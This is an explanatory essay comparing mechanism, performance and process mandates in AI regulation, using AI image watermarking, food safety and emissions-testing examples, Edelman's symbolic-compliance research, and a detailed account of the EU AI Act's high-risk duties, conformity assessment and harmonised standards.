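# Technical Controls Versus Process Documentation in AI Regulation

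## What it means to require a mechanism or a process

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad styles. Some rules require a product to contain a mechanism, such as a hidden mark in every image an AI system generates, or a working opt-out from data collection. Other rules require the company to assess risks, write policies, train staff and keep records. The European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, contain rules of both styles, as do the rules for medical device software. It is an empirical question which style does more to change what AI systems do in use. Much of the vocabulary for asking it comes from older fields of regulation, such as food safety, chemical plants and car exhausts.

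### Three types of rule

A technical control mandate requires a product to contain a specified mechanism. A process mandate requires a company to plan, assess, document or manage risk, without specifying what the product must do. A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) compares a rule that every new car must have a specific type of catalytic converter, which mandates a mechanism, with a limit on exhaust emissions, which mandates a result. A process mandate would require the carmaker to study how its engines pollute, write a plan to reduce the pollution and keep records of carrying it out.

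Most scholars now call process mandates "management-based regulation," after the 2003 paper of that name by Coglianese and Lazer. They divided a company's work into planning, acting and output, and sorted rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage, technology rules to the acting stage, and performance rules to the output stage.

One example of a process requirement is HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points), a food safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry processors in 1996. The processor lists the hazards at every stage of production and finds the points where it can remove or reduce them. For each point, it sets a limit, decides how to check it and what to do if it isn't met, and keeps extensive records. The processor chooses the limits itself, since the rule doesn't prescribe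 a cooking temperature or a type of machine.

### The National Academies scheme

Everyday labels for these rules are confusing. People call management-system rules "performance-based" because they are flexible, although such rules require no particular performance. To clear this up, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, proposed four categories in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules by two distinctions. The first is whether a rule requires a means (an action, a technology, a practice) or an end (a result to reach or avoid). The second is whether the rule is narrow or broad, which the report calls "micro" or "macro". A micro rule targets one contributor to the problem the regulator wants to address, as a standard for car brakes targets one contributor to road deaths.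 A macro rule directs the company's attention to the whole problem.

The table below gives an example of each type from the National Academies, and a second for legislators who want people to be able to recognise AI-generated images. The rest of this section uses that same aim.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (narrow) | Install a particular type of valve. *Images: put a machine-readable mark in every output.* | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to a certain level. *Images: a detector must recognise a set share of outputs after ordinary editing.* |
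| Macro (broad) | Establish and carry out a safety management programme. *Images: assess the risk that outputs mislead people, and keep a policy against it.* | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. *Images: pay damages when an output deceives someone to their cost.* |

Technical control mandates are micro-means rules, performance standards are usually micro-ends rules, and process mandates are, for the most part, macro-means rules. However, a bare duty to retain certain documents, or to inspect equipment every six months, is a narrow command about means, so it belongs with technical control mandates even though it would ordinarily be called paperwork. A process mandate is "macro" because it requires thinking about the whole risk and deciding what to do about it. Macro-ends rules, chiefly liability and general duties of safety, mostly take effect after harm has happened and give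 an inspector little to check beforehand.

Labelling rules require information disclosure, which Coglianese and Lazer treat as a goal rather than a separate type of regulation. A regulator can pursue disclosure to the public by dictating either the means or the result, which is why laws with the same aim, making AI-generated images recognisable, can differ so much.

### One aim written three ways

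A rule might require every image the system generates to carry a machine-readable mark identifying it as AI-generated. An inspector can generate some images and look for the mark in the files, which takes minutes and gives a yes-or-no answer.

How much this achieves depends on the mark. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, distinguishes metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the picture, from watermarks, which are faint patterns in the pixels that only a matching detector can read. Metadata is easy to add, but anyone with basic tools can delete it, and many social media platforms strip it from uploads to save space or protect privacy. A company could therefore pass the inspection by adding one metadata field, while the pictures most people see on social media remained as hard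 to recognise as before. Requiring a watermark would help less than it might seem, because ordinary compression or slight resizing can destroy the simplest kind, which overwrites the least significant bits of each pixel's value.

The detection-rate rule is meant to close that gap. Montgomery and colleagues, following earlier work by the economist David Hemenway, say that a performance standard needs a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. For images, the requirement is that the system's outputs stay recognisable. The criterion might be that the company's detector recognises at least 95% of them and wrongly flags at most 1% of other images (both figures invented for illustration). A plausible test, from Fritz, is to compress the images as JPEG files at quality settings of 75 and 50, blur them, resize them and crop them to the central 80%, measuring both rates again after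 each operation.

Both numbers matter, because a detector that flagged every picture would score 100% on the first. Even a low rate of false alarms can make many of the flags wrong when few of the pictures come from the system. If 50 of 1,000 pictures came from the system, a detector that just met the two limits would correctly flag 47 or 48 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so about one flag in six would be a mistake.

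An inspector now needs a laboratory, a sample of images and access to the detector. A score means little unless the inspector knows which images were tested, because a company that picks its own sample can pick easy ones. The company can also design a watermark that withstands only the listed edits. Fritz doubts that any method can fully resist an attack in which a second generative model redraws the image without the watermark.

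Companies can also cheat on the test, and diesel engines are the standard example. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how Volkswagen programmed its engines to meet the emissions limit when connected to laboratory monitors, while on the road they emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. Makers of heavy truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. In both cases, behaving differently on the road gave the engines more power and better fuel efficiency. An AI image company could have a comparable motive, because some watermarking methods lower picture quality or make the outputs less varied. It could in principle apply a strong watermark only to the accounts that testers use.

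The last version is the duty to assess risk and keep a policy. The company must analyse how its images might mislead people, adopt proportionate measures, train its staff and review these arrangements periodically. An inspector reads the documents to check that an assessment exists, covers the required headings and was signed by someone with authority. A diligent inspector would also interview engineers and compare the policy with the product, which takes time and some expertise.

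A company can easily meet a process requirement without changing its image generator. It can write an assessment that rates the risk as low, name a clause in its terms of service as the safeguard, and run an annual training session. This is usually called paper compliance, which means meeting a rule's documentation requirements without changing what the product does in use.

That outcome is not inherent in process mandates. Under HACCP, government inspectors may take their own samples, and a processor that ships contaminated food breaks the rule even if its plan is complete. Legislators could attach the same kind of check to a policy on images. A company that took its assessment seriously might also find problems that no legislator had listed, which is the main argument for process mandates.

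### Mixed laws, and two meanings of "demonstrable"

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* reports that safety regimes often combine several types of rule, and that regulators tend to use management-system rules alongside narrow ones aimed at specific risks. Even a single sentence of law can mix types, as when it requires protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end). The difference between a means and an end is sometimes only a matter of wording. Montgomery and colleagues quote a US court's remark that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that vehicles must have lights.

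California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, part of a state law on AI transparency, mixes types of requirement in its rules for images. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images their systems create and offer users a visible one, which is a technical control mandate. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the hidden disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. This requires a result but sets no numerical threshold. An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly adds that providers must offer a free detection tool and contractually require companies that license their systems to maintain the disclosure.

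The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the AI Act's marking duty, combines technical controls with process documentation. Companies that sign it generally commit to digitally signed metadata plus a watermark, to marks that remain detectable after operations such as recompression, cropping and screenshots, and to a documented compliance process with staff training. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based rules suit AI best, but they accept that a regulation might also require a specific behaviour, such as a chatbot responding to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline.

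Under mixed laws, it is important to ask what counts as proof. When a law requires a company to be able to "demonstrate" a safeguard, the proof can be a test in which an outsider runs the product and observes the result, or a document in which the company gives its own account. The European code combines the two. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may show compliance through "documented internal testing", subject to review by the authorities. The company chooses the benchmark, and the authority first receives a report of the test. The code gives authorities access to the marking and detection tools on reasoned request, so they could repeat the test if they had the staff.

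Having outsiders repeat a test is very useful. Regulators learned of Volkswagen's deception only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

### From document to harm

Claims about the strengths of each type of rule are too often anecdotal, according to the National Academies, and systematic research on what works under which conditions is lacking. Part of the difficulty is that studies measure different things. One counts policies, another tests products, and a third looks at injuries. A chain of five links puts these measurements in order, here with the image example attached:

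1. A document exists. The company has a written policy that its images will carry a mark.
2. The control is installed. The version of the generator that customers use adds the mark.
3. The control works. A detector finds the mark after ordinary editing and makes few errors.
4. Deployed behaviour changes. Deployed behaviour is what a system in actual use does to people or data, as distinct from what its documents say. For images, the system's pictures in circulation are now recognisable where people come across them.
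5. Harm falls. Fewer people are deceived.

Each type of rule, if followed exactly, ensures a different link. The policy duty ensures that the document exists, the mark rule ensures that a control is installed, and the detection rate ensures that a control works under test conditions. None of the three, as written, ensures the fourth link.

The chain can break at any link. A documented control may never be installed, simply because lawyers write the policy, engineers ship the product, and nobody compares the two. An installed control can be technically sound and still fail to do its job. Fritz points out that C2PA, the leading industry standard for signed image metadata, does not require anyone to verify the statements under the signature, so a valid signature can accompany a false claim about where a picture came from. The diesel engines broke the chain one link later, since their emissions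 controls worked in the laboratory but behaved differently on the road.

Harm can persist or take a new form even when deployed behaviour changes. Early American airbags met their performance standard and protected many people, but the test used dummies the size of an average adult man. The bags deployed at speeds suited to that body and killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. With AI-generated images, the more likely problem is that people who mean to deceive will switch to a generator that adds no mark, even if every law-abiding company marks its images faithfully. Fritz considers it unlikely that all AI content will ever carry marks, particularly where bad actors are involved.

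Small losses at each link compound. If nine in ten companies that succeed at one link also succeed at the next, then of 100 companies with a policy, about 66 reach the end of the chain. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, and the true rates could be much lower or differ greatly from link to link, so a count of policies is a poor measure of harm.

A good result also does not by itself show that a policy or rule produced it. A company with no written policy may have an excellent watermark because an engineer thought it was a good idea. Complaints about deceptive images might drop after a rule takes effect because viewers have grown more suspicious or have stopped bothering to complain. Attributing the drop to the rule requires a comparison with companies or places that the rule did not cover.

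## What regulatory theory predicts

Scholars of regulation disagree about how much regulators can achieve by requiring companies to plan and keep records. Some favour these process mandates wherever companies understand their own risks better than a regulator could. Others expect that companies will often respond to vague duties by producing paperwork without changing what they do.

### When officials know too little to write a better rule

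Coglianese and Lazer observe that any type of rule would work if writing, monitoring and enforcing rules cost nothing. Officials could specify the right technology in infinite detail and revise the rule whenever a better technology appeared. But agencies have limited budgets, so the choice depends on which type of rule reaches a given goal at the lowest combined cost to government and companies.

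That cost depends mainly on how cheaply officials can measure the result they care about and how similar the companies are. Companies are similar if most of them run much the same operations and their technology stays fairly stable over the years. If measurement is cheap, a performance standard is workable, and each company can look for its own least expensive way to meet it. If the companies are similar, officials can identify one good control and require it everywhere. A process mandate is most justified where results are hard to measure and companies differ or keep changing.

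Food processing fits that description. Perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results come back, and contamination varies even within a single batch. Plants vary too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) remarked that even in a trade as narrow as fruit juice, no two processors work with the same supplies, techniques and buildings.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that good management might outperform the available technology even in a uniform industry. They also say that a regulator can analyse each part of a problem separately, which could mean requiring a fixed control for one part and a plan for the rest.

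### Why companies might not act on what they know

A company's superior knowledge helps the public only if the company has a reason to use it. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. The company first decides whether to plan, at a cost of C. Once it has a plan, it learns what carrying it out would be worth to the company. Call this M, which can be negative. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The company's payoffs are:

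- no plan: −P1
- a plan that stays in the drawer: −C − P2
- a plan carried out: M − C

So a company with a plan carries it out only if M is greater than −P2, which means that acting must either pay for itself or cost less than the expected penalty for not acting.

If M is positive, the government only has to make companies look for improvements. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxic Use Reduction Act, which requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The economist Lori Bennear later tested laws of this kind with plant data. Coglianese and Lazer think companies more often gain from neither planning nor carrying out the plans, so the government has to enforce both.

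Policing only the second step can discourage companies from planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the company, which will plan if doing so costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value of planning drops to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not plan. A company that has to plan anyway has a similar reason to leave out any hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find themselves, which are the ones where officials most need the company's knowledge.

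The early years of American food safety planning gave this worry some support. FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the records. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all involving an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60% after the planning rule took effect, depending on the product. The department had introduced numerical Salmonella limits alongside the plans, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from planning.

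### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets the conditions for process mandates about as fully as any technology could. They use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules about a system's design or performance, and "leash" to mean a process mandate under which people at the company keep monitoring and correcting the system.

Much of their case rests on the variety of AI systems, which differ in design, training data, uses and potential harms, all of which change quickly. General-purpose models add to this problem because users keep finding uses that the developer never planned for. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that uses such a model to take orders and later to answer customers' questions about allergens. A test designed for order-taking would miss the new and much more serious risk. Developers are better placed than officials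 to notice such changes, although the models often surprise them too.

Coglianese and Crum's other main reason is that an AI system needs continuing vigilance, whereas a roadside guardrail works with nobody present. They cite a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian it had detected 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more night-time testing. But a performance standard for detecting pedestrians in the dark might also have exposed the fault.

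The argument from variety is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for particular functions. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted brake should pass the same test as any other brake, and that performance standards can suit a general-purpose model doing one well-defined job. Marking generated images is also a narrow function, and very different systems can perform it. A regulator could follow Coglianese and Lazer's advice to split problems into parts by mandating the mark and using a process mandate for the wider risks.

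Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, question whether companies have the knowledge that process mandates depend on. They focus on agentic AI, systems that choose their own steps towards a goal and act without human approval. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. A bank that uses the model knows its own business but may never hear about the weaknesses, so its risk assessment could be sincere and still miss the main danger. But officials writing a fixed rule would lack the same knowledge, so this problem with process mandates is not much of an argument for fixed rules.

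### Symbolic compliance

Coglianese and Crum concede that without audits, process mandates can end in paper compliance. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman built a theory around that outcome and also argued that courts can come to accept the paperwork as proof of compliance.

She studied American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but didn't clearly define it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her work, lists three features of a law that leave organisations to decide what compliance means: ambiguity, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement. Process mandates are by definition rules about procedure, and they are often ambiguous too, since they tend to call for "appropriate" measures.

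Employers responded to the Act by creating equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. These spread among companies until having them looked like obeying the law. Many did little in practice, for example because the compliance officer had no authority over hiring. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that the companies' idea of compliance then entered the legal system through lawyers on both sides, and eventually through judges. She calls this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

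Edelman and her co-authors tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without seriously examining whether it worked. In one case, a harassment policy told employees to complain to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer.

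Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, report that in the federal appeals courts such deference rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. For each structure that a judge accepted without examining it, the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case were about two-thirds lower, with other features of the case held constant. The reduction was nearly the same, about 70%, when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate.

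Written opinions can't show what moved a judge, who may have decided first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because it was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. The quality of a company's risk management is similarly hard to observe.

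The civil rights statutes prohibited employers from discriminating but did not require any of these policies, so a judge who looked only at the policy had skipped the question of whether the employer discriminated. Under a process mandate for AI, the law requires the policy or assessment itself. A court could therefore accept a well-formatted assessment without making a legal error, which suggests that Edelman's problem could be worse in AI regulation than in employment law.

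But not all structures are symbolic. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements with goals and timetables, for which the government held employers accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves for future research the conditions under which symbolic structures might work. Ari Waldman later applied Edelman's theory to technology companies in his fieldwork on privacy compliance.

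### Who can check

One answer to symbolic compliance is to require things outsiders can test. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit is enough to see whether a plant has installed refrigeration equipment. Checking that it keeps its surfaces clean takes an almost constant presence, because staff may clean only when the inspector is there. A software control is a bit like both, since a company can install it and then quietly switch it off. But if users can see the control, then researchers, journalists, competitors and anyone else with an ordinary account can test it on any day without telling the company.

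A risk assessment usually sits in a company's files. Massachusetts, for instance, treats toxics plans as proprietary and keeps them from the public. A reader who obtains such a document still can't tell from the text whether it omits the worst risk, and without access to the company must largely trust it. Some mechanisms are no easier to check. A filter on training data may leave little trace in what a model produces, so an outsider would again depend on the company's word.

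Defenders of process mandates reply that an easily tested control may be the wrong one. Technology changes, and a company that has installed the required device has little reason to look for a better one. Fixed rules also encourage companies to satisfy the wording without fixing the problem. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in a model. A developer can delete the variable and pass inspection even if the model learns to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. The ban may even stop developers from finding and fixing this discrimination.

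### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates both arguments. Suppose a company cares only about money, a control costs it 100, a document costs it 10 and the fine for a violation is 300.

Under a rule that requires the control, inspectors detect a missing one with probability 0.5. Leaving it out costs 0.5 × 300 = 150 on average, so the company pays 100 to install it.

Under a rule that requires a risk assessment and suitable measures, an honest company pays 10 for the document and 100 for the control, or 110 in total. A cynical company writes an empty document and installs nothing. If inspectors detect this with probability 0.1, its expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 40, so it chooses the empty document. It would skip the document altogether only if inspectors were also very bad at noticing missing files.

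The type of rule matters less here than the quality of inspection. Under either rule, the company installs the control if the chance of getting caught is above one in three, because the control costs a third of the fine. If that chance stays at one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 for the company to install the control.

Now suppose the required control is useless for half of all systems, and a different control, also costing 100, would work for those. The table shows the results for 100 companies with one system each.

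| Rule and chance of detection | What each company does | Cost to each company | Systems protected if the control suits all | Systems protected if it suits half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control required, 0.5 | Installs the required control | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Assessment required, 0.1 | Writes an empty document | 40, including expected fines | 0 | 0 |
| Assessment required, 0.5 | Assesses honestly and installs what works | 110 | 100 | 100 |

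The mismatch alone doesn't reverse the ranking, because 50 protected systems are still better than none. But if inspectors can recognise an empty assessment half the time, the process mandate protects twice as many systems and costs companies less per protected system (110 against 200).

The ranking can also reverse when inspectors are poor, if enough companies have their own reasons to act once they have studied the problem. If 60 of the 100 companies found that a suitable control paid for itself, the process mandate would protect 60 systems and the fixed control 50. As the fixed control ages and suits fewer systems, fewer such companies are needed to reverse the ranking. If it suited only 5 of the 100 systems, 6 companies would be enough.

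Edelman's theory bears on the detection figure because courts can overturn fines. If inspectors spot 40% of empty documents but judges uphold only a quarter of the resulting fines, the effective probability is back to 0.1. Hiring better inspectors would then achieve little unless judges also examined the practices behind the paperwork.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These arguments lead to several predictions about what companies do under real laws:

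1. **Visible controls.** Companies should install controls that outsiders can test more often than controls that only the company can see, as long as regulators actually impose fines. If violations are easy to spot and nobody pays for them, many companies should leave the control out.
2. **Documents and behaviour.** Policies and assessments should be much more common than the changes they describe, especially where the duty is vague and inspectors lack technical skill. It would count against Edelman if companies with fuller documents reliably ran better-behaved systems.
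3. **Private benefit.** Process mandates should improve results most where planning uncovers measures that save the company money. Where the measures are costly, companies should act only under expert inspection.
4. **Narrow compliance.** Under fixed-control rules, researchers should find controls that are present and pass the test while the harm continues by another route. This should be more common under older rules and across more varied systems.
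5. **Deference over time.** If Edelman is right, regulators and courts should increasingly accept documents without testing the product, even when the law itself stays the same. If lack of inspection capacity is the main problem, as Coglianese and Lazer's account suggests, agencies that hire technical staff should become harder to satisfy with paperwork.

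## What the EU AI Act requires and how conformity is assessed

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it is part of a regulated product or is one itself. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including face recognition and other biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside assessment.

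Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer with software that ranks job applicants, is a deployer. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the Act's text can show only what providers will have to build and who will check it.

### Mechanism, result or process

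The table classifies the provider's main duties. The quotations come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the amendments marked.

| Article | Decisive words | Type | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | "established, implemented, documented and maintained" | Process | Which risks matter, what to do about them, what to test |
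| 10, data | "data governance and management practices"; "sufficiently representative" | Process, plus a result without a number | How to look for bias and how much is too much |
| 11, technical documentation | "drawn up before that system is placed on the market" | Process (a document) | How to argue that the system complies |
| 12, logging | "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | Mechanism | Which events to record, in most cases |
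| 13, transparency | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Result without a number, plus a document | How much explanation is enough |
| 14, human oversight | "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | Result without a number, with some mechanisms | Which controls to build and which to leave to the deployer |
| 15, accuracy and security | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Result without a number | The metric and the level |
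| 17, quality management | "written policies, procedures and instructions" | Process | Nearly all of the content |

Article 11, which requires technical documentation, is a borderline case. The National Academies would class its fixed list of contents as a narrow rule about means, but it counts as a process duty here because the documentation does not change the product.

Risk management under Article 9 works much like the food safety plans of the 1990s. The provider identifies and estimates foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, updates the analysis with data from actual use, and adopts measures in response. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't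 specify who decides this. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It chooses these metrics and thresholds itself, so the testing requirement doesn't set a fixed level of performance.

Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number or a test. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but has no deadline. The provider chooses an accuracy metric, measures the system and declares the figure in the instructions for use. The declared figure has some value because a deployer can compare it with its own results and an authority can repeat the test. But if applicant-ranking software agrees with experienced recruiters 70% of the time, the Act gives no way to decide whether 70% is appropriate.

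The data rules in Article 10 have the same weakness. The provider must examine its data for possible bias and take "appropriate measures" to deal with it, but no article sets the largest acceptable gap between groups. Under strict conditions, the provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which avoids the drawback of a flat ban on using race in a model.

Article 17 combines these duties in a quality management system, which is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its products. The system must cover 13 subjects, from a compliance strategy and data handling to incident reports and managers' responsibilities. The procedures must specify which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often to run them. This could help a company that used to test haphazardly. But a company can follow its procedures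 exactly and still release a poor product if it has set low thresholds.

### Logging and human oversight

Article 12 is the only one of these articles that plainly requires a component in the software. The system must log events "relevant for" identifying dangerous situations or substantial changes, monitoring after sale, and the deployer's own monitoring. An inspector can quickly see whether a system writes a log, but the provider mostly decides what goes into it.

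One provider of applicant-ranking software might record logins, crashes and version updates, while another records every applicant's score and the data behind it. Only the second log would help anyone discover later that the software ranked women lower. An authority could argue that the first log is inadequate, but it would have to argue about which events are relevant, because Article 12 has no general list of events to record. It does require remote biometric identification systems to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

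Providers must keep logs for at least six months and give authorities access to them on a reasoned request. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's control, so an authority may have to get the logs from another source when the software runs on a customer's servers.

Human oversight under Article 14 is a looser requirement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

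One provider might therefore block every rejection until a recruiter has opened the applicant's file. Another might add an override button and a paragraph in the manual asking recruiters to use their judgement. Both could claim to comply. An inspector can test the button but cannot confirm a recruiter's understanding or awareness by examining the software. Experiments are needed to determine whether such powers help people catch errors.

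Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially serious.

### Who examines a system before sale

Before selling a system, a provider must show that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For some systems, this involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out outside assessments. Article 43 determines which procedure applies.

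| System | Procedure | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and policing | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses it |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | Notified-body assessment (Annex VII) | Required |
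| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's procedure, with parts of Annex VII added | Depends on the product law |

Internal control has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the information in its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

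The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE mark to indicate conformity with EU law, and keeps the documents for ten years. Nobody outside the company tests the system or reads the file before sale. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system, and the signed test reports go into the file, but internal control itself is a review of documents and procedures.

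Internal control does not require an outside check for violations before sale, so the pressure to comply must come from inspections afterwards, when authorities can demand the documentation and logs. How often they do so will depend on their staffing and priorities.

The notified-body procedure in Annex VII has more steps:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its quality management documents and technical documentation.
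2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs this.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out "adequate tests" itself, "as appropriate".
5. It issues a certificate or refuses with reasons. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years.
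6. It audits the provider periodically, and can test the system again during those audits.

The notified body can also inspect the trained model, including its parameters, but only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. If the provider's test reports satisfy the notified body, it can issue the certificate, officially called a "technical documentation assessment certificate", without running the system. Even so, review by an outsider who can access the data and run tests is a much stronger check than internal control. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

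AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's own conformity assessment procedure. The assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system, and the powers in Annex VII to demand data and run tests also apply. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product containing AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

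A conformity assessment covers an AI system as it stood at the time, but AI products change constantly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. Companies therefore don't need a new assessment for every planned update, but the quality of the advance description becomes important.

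### Harmonised standards and the people who write them

Engineers need more detail than words like "appropriate" provide. The Act leaves much of that detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they then have to show for themselves that their systems meet the requirements.

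Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for high-risk AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), covers quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives companies a framework for "governance, life cycle control, documentation, and consistency". Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and that "quality" in the standard means compliance. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

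The rest were still under development in October. They include standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, and technical standards on bias and data quality. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May.

This order matters because management standards and technical standards are used to check different things. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor could use it to check whether the maker of applicant-ranking software has a procedure for bias tests and follows it. A technical standard on bias could supply the numbers missing from Article 10 by specifying which groups to compare, which error rates to measure and what gap counts as a failure. But it could also require only that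 the provider measure bias and record the result, which would make it a process rule on a technical subject.

For biometrics, complete standards would also reduce outside checking. A provider that can't yet apply harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements must go to a notified body. Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them fully can choose internal control instead. This is reasonable if the standards contain demanding tests with clear pass marks. If they mostly contain procedures, the provider can replace an outside examination with its own declaration that it followed them.

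So it matters who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. In its reply to the inquiry that followed, the European Commission said it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity" and said it may not interfere with technical content as long as the standards follow the law. Its seven representatives on the committee are observers and don't take part in drafting.

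The Commission reviews each standard before citing it and can reject it. The European Parliament and member states can object after citation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts in a trial review. Consumer representatives also contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The complaint nonetheless led the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, to ask the Commission in November 2026 for more transparency in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

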